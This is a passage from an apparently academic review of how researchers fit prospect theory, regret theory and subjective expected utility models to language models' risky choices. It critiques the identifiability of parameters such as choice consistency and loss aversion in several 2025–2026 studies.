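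These relations hold for an agent that answers immediately. If an agent reasons before answering, the probabilities of its answer tokens depend on the reasoning it has just written. Suppose its reasoning favours A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and it then gives the favoured option a probability of 99.9%. Overall, the agent chooses A about 70% of the time, so the log-odds of A are 0.85. A researcher who generates one reasoning text and reads the token probabilities after it will find log-odds of 6.9 or −6.9, which make the agent look almost deterministic because they leave out the variation in its reasoning.

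Reasoning raised β in all four models that Buchanan and Foster tested, from 0.04 to 0.18 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.31 to 0.61 for Qwen 3 8B. They interpret the increase as more deterministic choice. If the estimates come from token probabilities read after one reasoning text per question, β could rise even if the agent's overall choices became no more consistent. Risk aversion fell in two of the models and rose in the other two. Position effects grew in all four and changed direction in Qwen 3 8B. Estimates from immediate answers therefore predict poorly how the same model will choose after reasoning. Buchanan and Foster limit their main claim to the preference a model has before it reasons.

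*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports immediate answers and answers after reasoning separately. For answers longer than one token, it multiplies the probabilities of the tokens and includes the probability of stopping, so that short and long answers are comparable. To estimate the choice probability of an agent that reasons, the researcher has to generate many reasoning texts for each question and average the final probabilities. In the example, averaging the log-odds instead would give 2.8, or a 94% chance of choosing A, although the agent chooses A 70% of the time.

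## Prospect theory fitted to language models

The formula that Buchanan and Foster fitted has one preference parameter, risk aversion. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options, has three:

- Curvature, σ. A gain of x dollars has a value of x^σ, the same power function as in the coin-flip example. A σ below 1 makes an agent cautious about gains and willing to gamble to avoid losses.
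- Loss aversion, λ. A loss of x dollars has a value of −λx^σ, so with λ = 2 a loss counts twice as much as a gain of the same size.
- Probability weighting, γ. A probability p counts as w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ). With γ = 0.7, a 10% chance counts as 17% and a 90% chance as 78%.

In prospect theory, each option is called a prospect, and its value is a weighted sum of the values of its outcomes. The softmax choice rule adds a fourth parameter, β. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated σ at 0.88 and λ at 2.25 for people. Published estimates of λ for language models range from 0.01 to 1,000, and much of that spread comes from how the parameters were fitted.

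### Why loss-only choices cannot measure loss aversion

Suppose an agent with σ = 0.88 and no probability weighting must choose between a 50% chance of losing $100 and a sure loss of $50. The gamble is worth −28.8λ and the sure loss −31.3λ, so the log-odds of gambling are 2.5βλ. An agent with β = 0.1 and λ = 2.25 gambles 64% of the time, and so does one with β = 0.225 and λ = 1. Choices between losses cannot distinguish these two agents, because λ multiplies the value of both options, so the predictions depend only on βλ. Choices between gains do not involve λ.

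A mixed gamble does separate the two pairs of values. When the agent chooses between doing nothing and taking an even chance of winning $100 or losing $50, the first pair predicts that it gambles 35% of the time and the second predicts 95%.

A researcher who has both gain-only and loss-only choices can still calculate λ by dividing the βλ estimated from losses by the β estimated from gains. This works only if the agent is equally consistent about gains and losses. Suppose its true λ is 1, but it chooses with β = 0.1 among gains and 0.225 among losses. The calculated λ is then 2.25, which implies that the agent takes the mixed gamble 35% of the time. If it chooses with β = 0.1 on the mixed gamble too, it will take the gamble 79% of the time.

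### A new name for the same parameter

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 language models with 360 people. The models include GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, all now behind the frontier. Every question came from three pairs of prospects:

- a 33% chance of 100, or a 34% chance of 96
- an 80% chance of 5,000, or a sure 3,500
- a 10% chance of 7, or a 20% chance of 4

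Each pair appeared both as gains and as losses, but no question mixed the two. Some questions stated the probabilities, while others showed a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option, to imitate learning from experience. Ge and colleagues also varied the order of the options and the kind of explanation they asked for. They put each of the resulting 324 questions to each language model ten times.

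Ge and colleagues first fitted the standard four parameters, but λ and β cannot both be identified from loss-only choices. Their main model therefore drops λ and has separate values of β for gains and losses. They treat the ratio of these two values as a proxy for loss aversion.

On these data, however, the two versions are the same model. The standard version predicts choices among gains from β and choices among losses from βλ. Calling these products β_gain and β_loss changes no prediction. The only differences are the limits of the search, which kept every parameter between 0.01 and 1,000, and its starting points. The published estimates bear this out for some agents and not for others. In the table, the standard rows show βλ as the β for losses:

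| Agent and presentation | Version | σ | γ | β, gains | β, losses | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, histories | New | 1.25 | 0.99 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 0.020 |
| | Standard | 1.25 | 1.00 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, histories | New | 0.55 | 0.88 | 7 | 0.8 | 0.027 |
| | Standard | 0.55 | 0.88 | 7 | 0.8 | 0.027 |
| GPT-5.1, stated probabilities | New | 0.87 | 0.81 | 1,000 | 802 | 0.001 |
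| | Standard | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.002 |
| People, stated probabilities | New | 0.87 | 0.79 | 96 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| | Standard | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 32 | 0.004 |

For people, the standard version implies extreme risk aversion and a λ of 66, while the new version gives values of σ and γ similar to those of the language models. The new version can express the standard solution exactly, since 0.49 and 32 are both within its limits, and the standard version can come very close to the new solution. The estimates must therefore differ because of where each search stopped. Ge and colleagues think the confounding of λ and β distorted the standard estimates, but changing the labels cannot have corrected the discrepancy.

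Three pairs of prospects contain too little information to identify the formula's four parameters. The formula has no term for the order of the options or for the explanation, so with stated probabilities it makes only six distinct predictions. GPT-5.1 nearly always takes the option with the higher expected value, so each answer gives little more than an inequality that the parameters must satisfy. If we scale payoffs to the largest amount in each pair, a mildly risk-averse agent (σ = 0.87, γ = 0.81) and a risk-seeking one (σ = 1.33, γ = 1.16) both make almost all the same choices as GPT-5.1. So does a risk-neutral agent with no probability weighting and β = 1,000.

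The confidence intervals show the problem too. Ge and colleagues computed them by simulating choices from the fitted parameters and refitting the model 1,000 times, which amounts to a parameter recovery test at a single point. For GPT-5.1, the estimate of σ is 0.87, which lies outside its interval of 1.28 to 1.35. For DeepSeek-R1, the interval for β_gain runs from 832 to 832. This zero width probably arises because the predictions hardly respond to β at such high values, so the search did not move, rather than because the estimate is precise.

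The human intervals are so wide that they weaken the comparison between people and language models. With stated probabilities, σ could lie anywhere from 0.32 to 3.59 and β_loss anywhere from 0.01 to 189. Ge and colleagues read the human β_loss of 0.01 as near-random choice about losses and note that it rises to 7 when people see histories. The interval for stated probabilities contains both values, so the data don't establish that β_loss changed. The human estimates also come from fitting everyone's answers together. If half the participants always gambled on a loss and the other half never did, the pooled fit would give a β_loss near zero although nobody chose at random.

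The β values fitted to GPT-4.1 are similarly ambiguous. With stated probabilities, β is 205 for gains and 0.01 for losses, and with histories it is 0.01 for gains and 39 for losses. In the study, conversational models, including GPT-4.1, often changed their choice when the options swapped positions, so its low β values may reflect position effects rather than random choice.

The study's main finding comes from correlating the agents' choice rates directly, so it does not depend on any of these parameters. Ge and colleagues found two clusters. Models trained for mathematical reasoning mostly chose as an expected-value maximizer would, with correlations of 0.86 to 1 among the well-known commercial ones. Conversational models had correlations below 0.5 and responded much more to order, to framing as gain or loss, and to the switch from stated probabilities to histories. Ge and colleagues advise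 reading the fitted values cautiously, through robust qualitative comparisons.

They also fitted a theory based on regret, in which the agent compares each outcome with what the other option would have paid. A difference of δ counts as δ plus a regret term of size κ|δ|^α, and a further parameter has the role of β. With stated probabilities, that parameter fell to its lower limit of 0.01 for every well-known model and for people, while κ ranged from 61 to 994 and α from 0 to 538. κ and this parameter can trade off much as λ and β do. DeepSeek-R1 has κ = 108 and α = 0, so its regret term is 108 whatever the difference in payoff, and with payoffs scaled to at most 1, δ itself hardly matters. The predictions then depend only on the product of 108 and 0.01.

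The regret fits were also poor. Correlations with actual choice rates reached 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash but were −0.26 for GPT-4.1 and −0.24 for people. With histories, no correlation exceeded 0.33. The human fit still had a mean squared error of 0.01, lower than for any of these language models. When choice rates stay close to one value, even a constant guess has a low error, so Ge and colleagues rely mainly on correlation.

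### Testing the fit before reading the parameters

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, ask whether prospect theory describes a language model's choices before they interpret its parameters. They took 35 lottery questions from an experiment by Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen (2010). In 28 of them, both options offer only gains. In the other seven, both options combine a possible gain with a possible loss, so the design can identify λ. Each language model answered every question 256 times, giving 8,960 choices per model.

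They count a fit as usable only if the predicted choice rates are within 20 percentage points of the actual ones on average and McFadden's pseudo-R² is at least 0.10. This pseudo-R² measures how much the model improves the log-likelihood over a coin toss, with 0 meaning no improvement.

| Agent | σ | λ | γ | Average error | Pseudo-R² | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.09 | No |
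| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.43 | 0.01 | 3.65 | 0.05 | 0.12 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 1.91 | 0.90 | 0.26 | 0.07 | No |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.60 | 1.21 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.23 | Yes |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.45 | 4.00 | 2.89 | 0.12 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.23 | Yes |
| People (earlier study) | 0.67 | 2.63 | 0.69 | – | – | – |

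Llama-3.1-8B shows why such a check is needed. The 95% interval for its σ is narrow, from 0.578 to 0.592, but the fitted model's predicted choice rates differ from the observed rates by 33 points on average. The interval is narrow because many repetitions make the estimate of the best-fitting σ precise, even when the best fit is poor. Qwen2.5-14B, whose λ looks the most human of the seven, also fails the check.

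A fit can pass both conditions even when some of its parameters can't be interpreted. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5-Mini both pass, although their λ values, 0.01 and 4.00, are apparently the limits of the search. The two conditions can also reject a correct decision model, because the R² condition partly tests how consistently the agent chooses its preferred option. An agent that followed prospect theory exactly but took its preferred option only 65% of the time would have a pseudo-R² of 0.07, even if the fit recovered its choice rates perfectly.

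A more serious weakness is that Wang and colleagues leave out β. They put the difference in value straight into the softmax rule, which fixes β at 1 with payoffs in dollars. The preference parameters must then also reflect how consistently the agent chooses. For example, one of the lotteries is a choice between a 30% chance of $40 (otherwise $10) and a 10% chance of $1,000 (otherwise $5). The second option is worth $85.50 more on average, so a risk-neutral agent with β = 0.05 takes the first about 1.4% of the time. With β fixed at 1 and no probability weighting, the model reproduces that rate with σ = 0.63. Fitting the same agent's expected choices on all 28 gain-only lotteries gives a σ of about 0.53.

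Wang and colleagues report that σ mostly falls between 0.4 and 0.6 for the models that pass, and they interpret this as a consistent degree of risk aversion. A risk-neutral agent with noisy choices would produce estimates in the same range. The estimate would also depend on the sampling temperature, which they set at 0.7. Halving the temperature would double the example agent's β and raise the σ that matches its choices on the $1,000 lottery from 0.63 to 0.71. A failed fit is equally ambiguous, because the cause may be the fixed β or a way of valuing prospects that the theory cannot capture. Estimating β instead of fixing it would add one parameter and would separate these explanations.

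### Replacing numbers with words

Wang and colleagues then asked whether the parameters stay the same when the questions express probabilities in words. To convert the words to numbers, they had each model choose between a stated chance of winning $100 and a chance described in words, such as "likely". A word's numerical equivalent was the stated chance at which the model picked each option equally often. For "likely", this was 65% with Qwen2.5-32B and 42% with Llama-3.1-8B. With Qwen2.5-7B it was 5% for "likely" and 20% for "unlikely", so for that model at least the method did not measure the ordinary meaning of the words.

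In the last stage they put pairs of these expressions into the original lotteries in place of the numbers, and refitted five of the models. The changes were large:

- Mistral-7B's λ went from 0.57 to 0.01, 0.01, 2.26 and 0.27 in four rounds that replaced different sets of numbers.
- Qwen2.5-7B's λ moved from the bottom of its range to the top in every round, and its pseudo-R² fell to between 0 and 0.03.
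- Qwen2.5-32B's σ stayed between 0.56 and 0.65, while its λ ranged from 0.95 to 2.01.

The verdicts on fit also changed. Qwen2.5-32B met both conditions when the options used numbers, but failed at least one in the last two rounds, when words replaced the numbers first in the riskier option and then in both. Qwen2.5-14B failed with numbers but passed in those two rounds.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models reveal different preferences when the same uncertainty is expressed differently, but the evidence that the uncertainty is the same is weak. The lotteries need pairs of expressions equivalent to 10% and 90%, and the study rescales each pair so that its two probabilities add up to 1. For Qwen2.5-32B it used "somewhat likely" and "almost certain", which that model had treated as 46% and 97.5%. Rescaled, they are 32% and 68%. The rescaled pairs are 26% and 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, and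 22% and 78% for Mistral-7B. The lotteries put into words therefore had different probabilities from the 10% and 90% they were meant to match, so different choices are not evidence of unstable preferences.

The first round also suggests that λ can change without a new attitude to losses. It put words only into the gain-only lotteries and left the seven questions that identify λ unchanged, yet Mistral-7B's λ fell from 0.57 to 0.01 and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 0.01 to 4.00. Either changes in the other parameters shifted λ, since the fit estimates all three together, or the models answered the unchanged questions differently because each prompt also listed their recent choices.

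The broader finding that fitted values depend on wording is still credible. Buchanan and Foster's risk-aversion estimates also changed when they reworded their questions but kept the numbers the same.

### Two conditions for interpreting λ

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) gives two conditions that must hold for λ to be meaningful. The study ran nine chat models, including GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K2.5, 30 times each on a set of 90 choices, split equally among mixed gambles, gain-only choices and loss-only choices. On average, half of the gain-only and loss-only choices offered a sure amount within 20% of the gamble's expected value, the range where choices are most informative. The study mainly examined the models' ratings of how gains and losses would feel. Rated one at a time, gains nearly always drew stronger ratings than equal losses,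 but this asymmetry largely disappeared when the models made choices.

Their first condition is that the data include mixed gambles, for the reason given above. They add that mixed gambles alone do not make λ a pure measure of loss aversion. When a single β is fitted to all the questions, λ also reflects how consistently the agent chooses among losses compared with gains.

The second condition concerns randomness. If the fitted model predicts 98% or more of the choices, Marks and Vollberg print λ in parentheses and do not interpret it. A second task, in which two of the models decided whether to buy stocks, shows why. In three of its six experimental conditions, the models made identical choices, buying whenever the possible gain was larger than the possible loss and never when the two were equal. The fit gave λ = 1.106 with a 95% interval of 1.101 to 1.115. But the smallest ratio of gain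 to loss above 1 that was possible in the questions was about 1.11. For an agent with linear utility that never errs, any λ between 1 and 1.11 therefore predicts exactly these choices, as would a slight preference for not buying with no loss aversion. Only one of the six experimental conditions passed the screen, with a λ of 1.007.

The screen can let through an agent that is nearly deterministic. In the first task, GPT-5-nano took the gamble 99.9% of the time when it had the higher expected value and 0.2% when it had the lower. When the expected values were equal, as they were in about a fifth of the questions, it took the gamble 14% of the time. These ties bring the fitted model's accuracy down to 95%, below the cut-off. The fitted λ of 1.005 must depend heavily on how GPT-5-nano breaks ties.

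λ also changes with the version of prospect theory. Marks and Vollberg fitted a three-parameter version with one curvature for gains and losses, and a four-parameter version with a curvature for each. (Both counts include β, and neither version has probability weighting.) Single questions without any history gave these values:

| Model | λ, three parameters, all choices | 95% interval | λ, four parameters, mixed gambles only |
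|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.070 | 1.058–1.083 | 1.046 |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.005 | 1.002–1.010 | 1.028 |

Both four-parameter values fall outside the intervals from the three-parameter fit. The two fits use different questions as well as different formulas, so we cannot say how much of the change comes from the extra curvature. The differences between the fits are small compared with the gap between the models' values and the human benchmarks that Marks and Vollberg cite, 2.25 and, from a recent meta-analysis, 1.96. How the questions were asked had a larger effect than the choice of fit. Kimi K2.5's three-parameter λ was 1.07 for single questions, 1.18 when the model could see its earlier answers, and 1.28 when all the questions came in one list.

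With two curvatures, λ also depends on the currency unit, which it doesn't with a single curvature. This is because λ compares a loss of one unit with a gain of one unit, and the ratio differs at other amounts. Llama 4 Maverick has the highest four-parameter λ of the nine, 1.59, with curvatures of 0.44 for gains and 0.31 for losses. A £1 loss therefore counts 1.59 times as much as a £1 gain, but a £12 loss counts only 1.13 times as much as a £12 gain. If the researchers had measured the same payoffs in pence, the same fit would have given a λ of 2.95, above the human benchmark.

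A minimum threshold for fit would have excluded this example. The four-parameter fit to all of Llama 4 Maverick's choices had a pseudo-R² of −0.13, which means that it predicted them worse than a constant probability equal to Maverick's overall rate of gambling. Without Maverick, the highest λ in the four-parameter fits is 1.19, for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A researcher who wants to interpret λ needs a fit threshold, a randomness screen and enough mixed gambles near the agent's point of indifference. The fit threshold excludes agents whose choices the formula cannot describe. Used alone, it favours agents like GPT-5.1 in Ge and colleagues' study, where the correlation between predicted and actual choice rates was 1.00 but risk aversion and risk seeking could not be distinguished from the data. The randomness screen guards against accepting such agents.

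### How well the parameters can be recovered in people

Prospect theory's parameters are hard to estimate in people too. Sloman and colleagues used cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version, to demonstrate the uneven recovery described earlier. They also found that how well one parameter can be recovered depends systematically on the others.

For example, when offered the mixed gamble of +$100 or −$50, an agent with β = 0.1 accepts 14% of the time if λ = 3 and 3% of the time if λ = 4, so a few hundred answers would tell the two values apart. With β = 1, the agent accepts less than once in ten million choices at either value. Telling the values apart for this more consistent agent requires a gamble with a larger gain, near the point where the agent would switch from rejecting to accepting.

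An experiment built around typical human preferences may have few questions near a language model's point of indifference. Someone with σ = 0.88 and λ = 2.25 is indifferent when the possible gain is about two and a half times the possible loss, while an agent with λ near 1 is indifferent when they are about equal. Questions that measure λ well in people can therefore leave it almost unconstrained in a language model, even if the model answers each one hundreds of times.

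### Are larger models more like prospect theory?

Wang and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that larger language models behave more as prospect theory describes. The same is true of their recommendation to use models with at least 14 billion parameters in systems that use the theory. In the cleanest comparison, within the Qwen2.5 family, the pseudo-R² is 0.12 at 7 billion parameters, 0.07 at 14 billion and 0.23 at 32 billion, while the average error is lowest for the smallest model. The 14-billion model, which meets the recommended size, fails both of the study's own conditions. Prospect theory fits GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash well, but they had different instructions, which let them reason before answering as long as they did not calculate expected values.

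Ge and colleagues' results suggest that training matters instead. With stated probabilities, the correlation between the fitted model and actual choices is 0.64 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 1.00 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is the same size. The correlation is only 0.57 for Qwen3-30B-Instruct, which is about four times as large.

The phrase "more like prospect theory" can also mean either that the formula predicts an agent's choices well or that the agent departs from expected value in the ways the theory was built to explain. The formula includes an expected-value maximizer as a special case, with σ, λ and γ all equal to 1 and a high β. A model that gets better at arithmetic will therefore fit prospect theory better while becoming less like the people the theory describes. In Marks and Vollberg's data, some version of prospect theory had the best BIC for eight of the nine models, partly because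 it could account for their preference for the sure option when expected values were equal. Most of those models had a λ within 0.1 of 1.

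## Separating beliefs, utilities and consistency in choices under uncertainty

The lotteries in the last section mostly had stated probabilities. In many decisions, the agent has to judge the probabilities for itself. A researcher who sees only the choices then doesn't know what the agent believes, what it wants, or how consistently it acts on both. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, published in July 2026, Jeff Helzner tries to measure the consistency without identifying the beliefs and wants.

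### Scoring decisions without an answer key

Helzner's standard is subjective expected utility (SEU). An agent meets this standard if it judges the probability of each outcome an option might have, assigns a utility to each outcome, and always takes an option with the highest expected utility. Helzner argues that anyone who accepts SEU as the standard needs a graded measure of how closely an agent conforms to it, but he doesn't claim that SEU is the only correct theory of rational choice.

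One of his test cases shows why such a measure would be useful. A language model reads several insurance claims and picks one for investigation. The three possible outcomes are that neither, one or both of two investigators agree that the claim warranted investigation. No list of correct choices exists, and compiling one would mean paying experts, who would disagree. Scoring the choices by their results would reward luck, since a sensible choice can turn out badly. The researcher can still test whether the choices are consistent with one another, as SEU requires.

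The decision model has three parts:

- Beliefs. A list of numbers, called features, describes each option. For each outcome, the model computes a weighted sum of the features, and softmax turns the sums into probabilities. The weights are the belief coefficients, and all options share them.
- Utilities. The worst outcome has a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The others lie in between, in a known order.
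- Choice. The softmax choice rule, with inverse temperature β, turns expected utilities into choice probabilities.

Helzner calls the inverse temperature the agent's sensitivity to SEU maximization. (He writes it as α and uses β for the belief coefficients; here β is still the inverse temperature.)

### How beliefs can offset utilities

Suppose an agent with β = 10 chooses between two claims. Claim A will convince either one investigator or neither, and the agent believes it has an 80% chance of convincing one. The agent gives that outcome a utility of 0.5, so claim A has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Claim B will convince both investigators or neither, and the agent believes it has a 30% chance of convincing both, so its expected utility is 0.3. The log-odds of choosing A are 10 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 1, so the agent chooses A 73% of the time.

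Another agent thinks claim A has only a 50% chance of convincing one investigator, but gives that outcome a utility of 0.8. Its expected utility for A is also 0.4, so it also chooses A 73% of the time. The choice depends only on the product of the belief and the utility, so no number of repetitions can separate them. If the researcher has other claims to compare, the shared coefficients limit how far the beliefs can adjust, so they can usually offset a change in the utilities only approximately. Helzner finds that realistic amounts of data barely separate beliefs from utilities, though he doesn't claim that the two are strictly non-identifiable in general.

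A question with stated probabilities does separate these two agents. When the choice is between convincing one investigator for certain and a gamble with a 65% chance of convincing both and a 35% chance of convincing neither, the first agent chooses the certain outcome 18% of the time and the second chooses it 82% of the time.

Beliefs can also offset β, so a fairly noisy agent that sees a large difference between two claims can behave just like a more consistent agent that sees a small one. For example, two claims might each convince either both investigators or neither. An agent with β = 10 that puts their chances of success at 60% and 40% chooses the first with log-odds of 10 × 0.2 = 2. An agent with β = 20 that puts the chances at 55% and 45% chooses it with the same log-odds, 20 × 0.1 = 2.

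### Conditions for identifying sensitivity

Helzner's first result assumes the expected utilities are known. β is then identifiable if the agent faces at least one set containing two options with different expected utilities, because dividing the log-odds between those options by the difference in their expected utilities gives β. When the researcher has to estimate the expected utilities from the same choices, the choices determine only the product of β and each difference. Helzner acknowledges this, and presents the accurate recovery of β as a result specific to his priors and designs, which the theorem does not guarantee.

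His second result covers gambles with stated probabilities, which involve no belief coefficients. Choices among them identify β and all the utilities together if the gambles vary in enough directions and a chain of shared choice sets connects them. With three outcomes, the first condition fails if every gamble has the same 20% chance of the middle outcome, because that outcome then adds the same amount to every option, so its utility cannot affect any choice. Helzner checked this condition directly for the 15 gambles in his simulations, and they meet it.

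The belief coefficients can be identified only if the options supply at least as many differences in expected utility as there are free coefficients, and a rank condition also holds. With three outcomes and five features, ten coefficients are free, because only differences between outcomes matter. Fifteen options supply up to 14 differences in expected utility, and Helzner found numerically that these can determine all ten coefficients locally, once β and the utilities are known. His application to language models has 32 features and 30 options. That gives 64 free coefficients with three outcomes and 96 with four, but at most 29 differences, so no amount of data from those options can determine them all.

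### What the simulated choices revealed

Helzner tested parameter recovery on 50 simulated agents that each made 25 choices. The 90% intervals for β contained the true value for 45 of the agents, matching the expected rate. The intervals for the utilities and belief coefficients were wide, and the joint posterior for these parameters barely differed from the prior.

Helzner describes the recovery of β as sharp, which is true only by comparison. In this design the best and worst options in a choice typically differ by about 0.52 in expected utility. Even if the researcher knew the expected utilities, an estimate of β from 25 choices between two options that far apart would have a standard error of about 0.8 when the true β is 1. The intervals also widen as β increases, and estimates of the largest values are too low because the prior pulls them toward its centre.

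A further experiment compared the value of different choices. In each of 100 rounds, Helzner simulated one agent and fitted the model to different selections of its choices:

| Change in the data | Error in estimates of β | Utilities |
|---|---|---|
| From 25 choices without stated probabilities to 50 | 27% smaller (90% interval 15% to 39%) | – |
| From 50 choices without stated probabilities to 25 with and 25 without | 8% larger (from 22% larger to 7% smaller) | Intervals 0.8% narrower (0.6% to 1.2%); error unchanged |

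Doubling the data clearly improved the estimates of β. Replacing half the choices with stated-probability gambles, which makes the utilities identifiable in principle, barely helped in practice. In *SEU Sensitivity*, on the project's website, Helzner (2026) says that such gambles resolve the confounding of beliefs and utilities. They do so with unlimited data, but in these simulations, 25 of them barely reduced the confounding.

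The gain is small partly because the simulated agents were so inconsistent. Their β had a median of 1, and 90% of the values lay between about 0.2 and 5. Suppose such an agent chooses between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or the worst. If β is 1, it takes the middle outcome 38% of the time when that outcome has a utility of 0, and 62% of the time when it has a utility of 1. These are the lowest and highest possible utilities, yet the percentages differ by only 24 points, and an estimate from 25 answers has a standard error of about 10 points. With β = 20, the percentage would go from almost 0% to almost 100%. The figure of under 1% therefore applies to this design and these agents. A consistent agent facing well-chosen gambles should reveal its utilities much faster, and Helzner lists choosing better gambles as future work.

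### Why calibration tests pass

The software passed simulation-based calibration for β, the utilities and the belief coefficients in both versions of the model, with 999 rounds for each version. This is consistent with the poor recovery, because a correct posterior passes the test however wide it is. Suppose the true utility of the middle outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the data contain no information about it. The correct 90% interval then runs from 0.05 to 0.95 and contains the true value in 90% of rounds.

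The usual version of the test also looks at one parameter at a time. In the example with claim A, the data may show that the belief times the utility is about 0.4 without showing what either one is. The posterior then lies along a curve of belief and utility pairs with that product. Checking the belief and the utility separately cannot reveal the curve. A joint check would also pass, because the curve accurately describes what the data leave open. Helzner concludes that no test of this type can measure how much we have learned from the data. To measure that, the researcher has to compare the width of the posterior with that of the prior, or look at the errors in a recovery test.

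### Two language models and two tasks

Helzner applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now well behind the frontier. The options were insurance claims in the first task and gambles on urns in the second, with a pool of 30 for each task. The gambles paid between $0 and $3, and many left the contents of the urn partly unknown. Each language model did each task at five sampling temperatures, from 0 to 1.5 for GPT-4o and from 0 to 1 for Claude. At each temperature, it faced 100 problems of two to four options in three different orders, and so made 300 choices.

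The features came from assessments that the language models wrote of each claim or gamble. An embedding model turned each assessment into a list of numbers, which Helzner reduced to 32 features. After writing the assessments, the language models chose among the options. Even in the urn task, the true contents of the urn were never a direct input to the decision model.

For each of the four combinations, Helzner estimated β at every temperature and fitted a line through the five values:

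| Language model and task | Change in β per unit of temperature | 90% interval | Probability that β falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

For GPT-4o on the urns, β fell from 110 at temperature 0 to 107, 99, 84 and 52 as the temperature rose. For Claude on insurance, β went up and down between 53 and 73. Helzner therefore reports an effect of temperature in two of the four cases and calls the other two inconclusive.

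These results don't establish that the two language models differ. The insurance data could reliably have revealed a slope for Claude only if it was steeper than about −36, so a slope as large as GPT-4o's would probably have gone undetected. The probability that GPT-4o's slope on insurance is steeper than Claude's is 0.82. An earlier analysis by Helzner (2026), *2×2 Factorial Synthesis*, shows how much the urn result depends on the highest temperature, 1.5, at which he didn't test Claude. Without the data at that temperature, the probability that GPT-4o's β falls is 0.77 on the urns, the same as Claude's, and 0.94 on insurance. Helzner regards the comparison as exploratory because he added two of the four combinations after the effect failed to replicate.

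The estimates at low temperature also make it unclear what β measures. At a sampling temperature of 0, any finite estimate of β must come from the prior or from a mismatch between the fitted expected utilities and the language model's own ranking. If sampling noise were the only source of inconsistency and the answer were a single token, β would fall by 70% as the temperature rose from 0.3 to 1.0, and by a third from 1.0 to 1.5. GPT-4o's β on the urns fell by 21% and 38% over the same ranges. The intervals are wide, but the pattern suggests that sampling noise matters mainly at the highest temperatures.

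### The scale of β in the application

With 32 features for 30 options, the belief coefficients can give every option any probabilities. Helzner points this out and says that his comparisons don't require the coefficients to be identifiable. But this flexibility also lets β and beliefs offset each other exactly. As in the example with 60% and 40%, we can pull all 30 expected utilities halfway toward 0.5, double β, and leave every choice probability unchanged. The choices therefore set only a lower bound on β. Above that bound, the estimate depends on the priors, including the prior for the belief coefficients, which determines how far apart the expected utilities are likely to be.

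Helzner's checks don't test this dependence. In the recovery tests, he drew the simulated agents' beliefs from the same prior that he used in the fit, so the spread of expected utilities was right on average. He also refitted the real choices with three other priors for β, which changed none of his conclusions, but he didn't vary the prior for the belief coefficients. The posterior for log β had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.29, compared with 0.75 in the prior, and some of this narrowing must come from the prior on beliefs.

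Comparisons within one task are safer because they use the same priors throughout. The features were new at every temperature, and a change in their spread could have shifted β. But the typical gap in expected utility that the features imply, before any choices are seen, stayed between 0.18 and 0.20 on insurance and between 0.10 and 0.12 on the urns. Changes that small cannot explain why GPT-4o's β on the urns halved.

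Helzner supports comparing values of β only within a shared design, and he rejects any claim that GPT-4o is more rational than Claude. Two tasks with different outcomes have different utility scales, and he calibrated a separate prior for each task. Even on the same task, the two language models wrote different assessments and so had different features. One embedding model processed both sets, and it may have lost distinctions that affected Claude's choices. A fall in β could also come from worse assessments, less consistent choices or both, so β describes the whole pipeline.

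### Does sensitivity measure conformity to a norm?

Helzner borrows a distinction from the philosopher Isaac Levi between being committed to a standard and living up to it. Most of us are committed to the laws of arithmetic and still make mistakes. On this reading, β measures how well an agent committed to SEU lives up to that commitment. The obvious way to test this reading is with an agent that follows a rule other than SEU with perfect consistency.

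Daniel Ellsberg devised the standard example in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that they think red is more likely than black, and the second implies the opposite. As *From Insurance to Urns* explains, no single pair of subjective probabilities and utilities can represent this pattern. The pattern is called ambiguity aversion because people avoid bets whose chances they don't know.

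Suppose an agent always judges a bet by its worst possible chance of winning. That chance is 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 2/3 for "black or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow", so the agent makes both of the usual choices every time. Its estimated β depends on where the decision model puts the beliefs:

- If the beliefs are about colours, the probabilities must add up. Let b be the probability of black. The log-odds are then β(1/3 − b) for the first choice and β(b − 1/3) for the second. One is always the negative of the other, so the best fit to these two choices is a coin flip for each. With other questions in the data to fix the beliefs, this agent would seem to choose at random.
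- If each bet has its own beliefs, the model can use the four worst-case chances directly. The log-odds are then β/3 for both choices, and the estimate of β rises without limit. The agent seems to conform perfectly to SEU.

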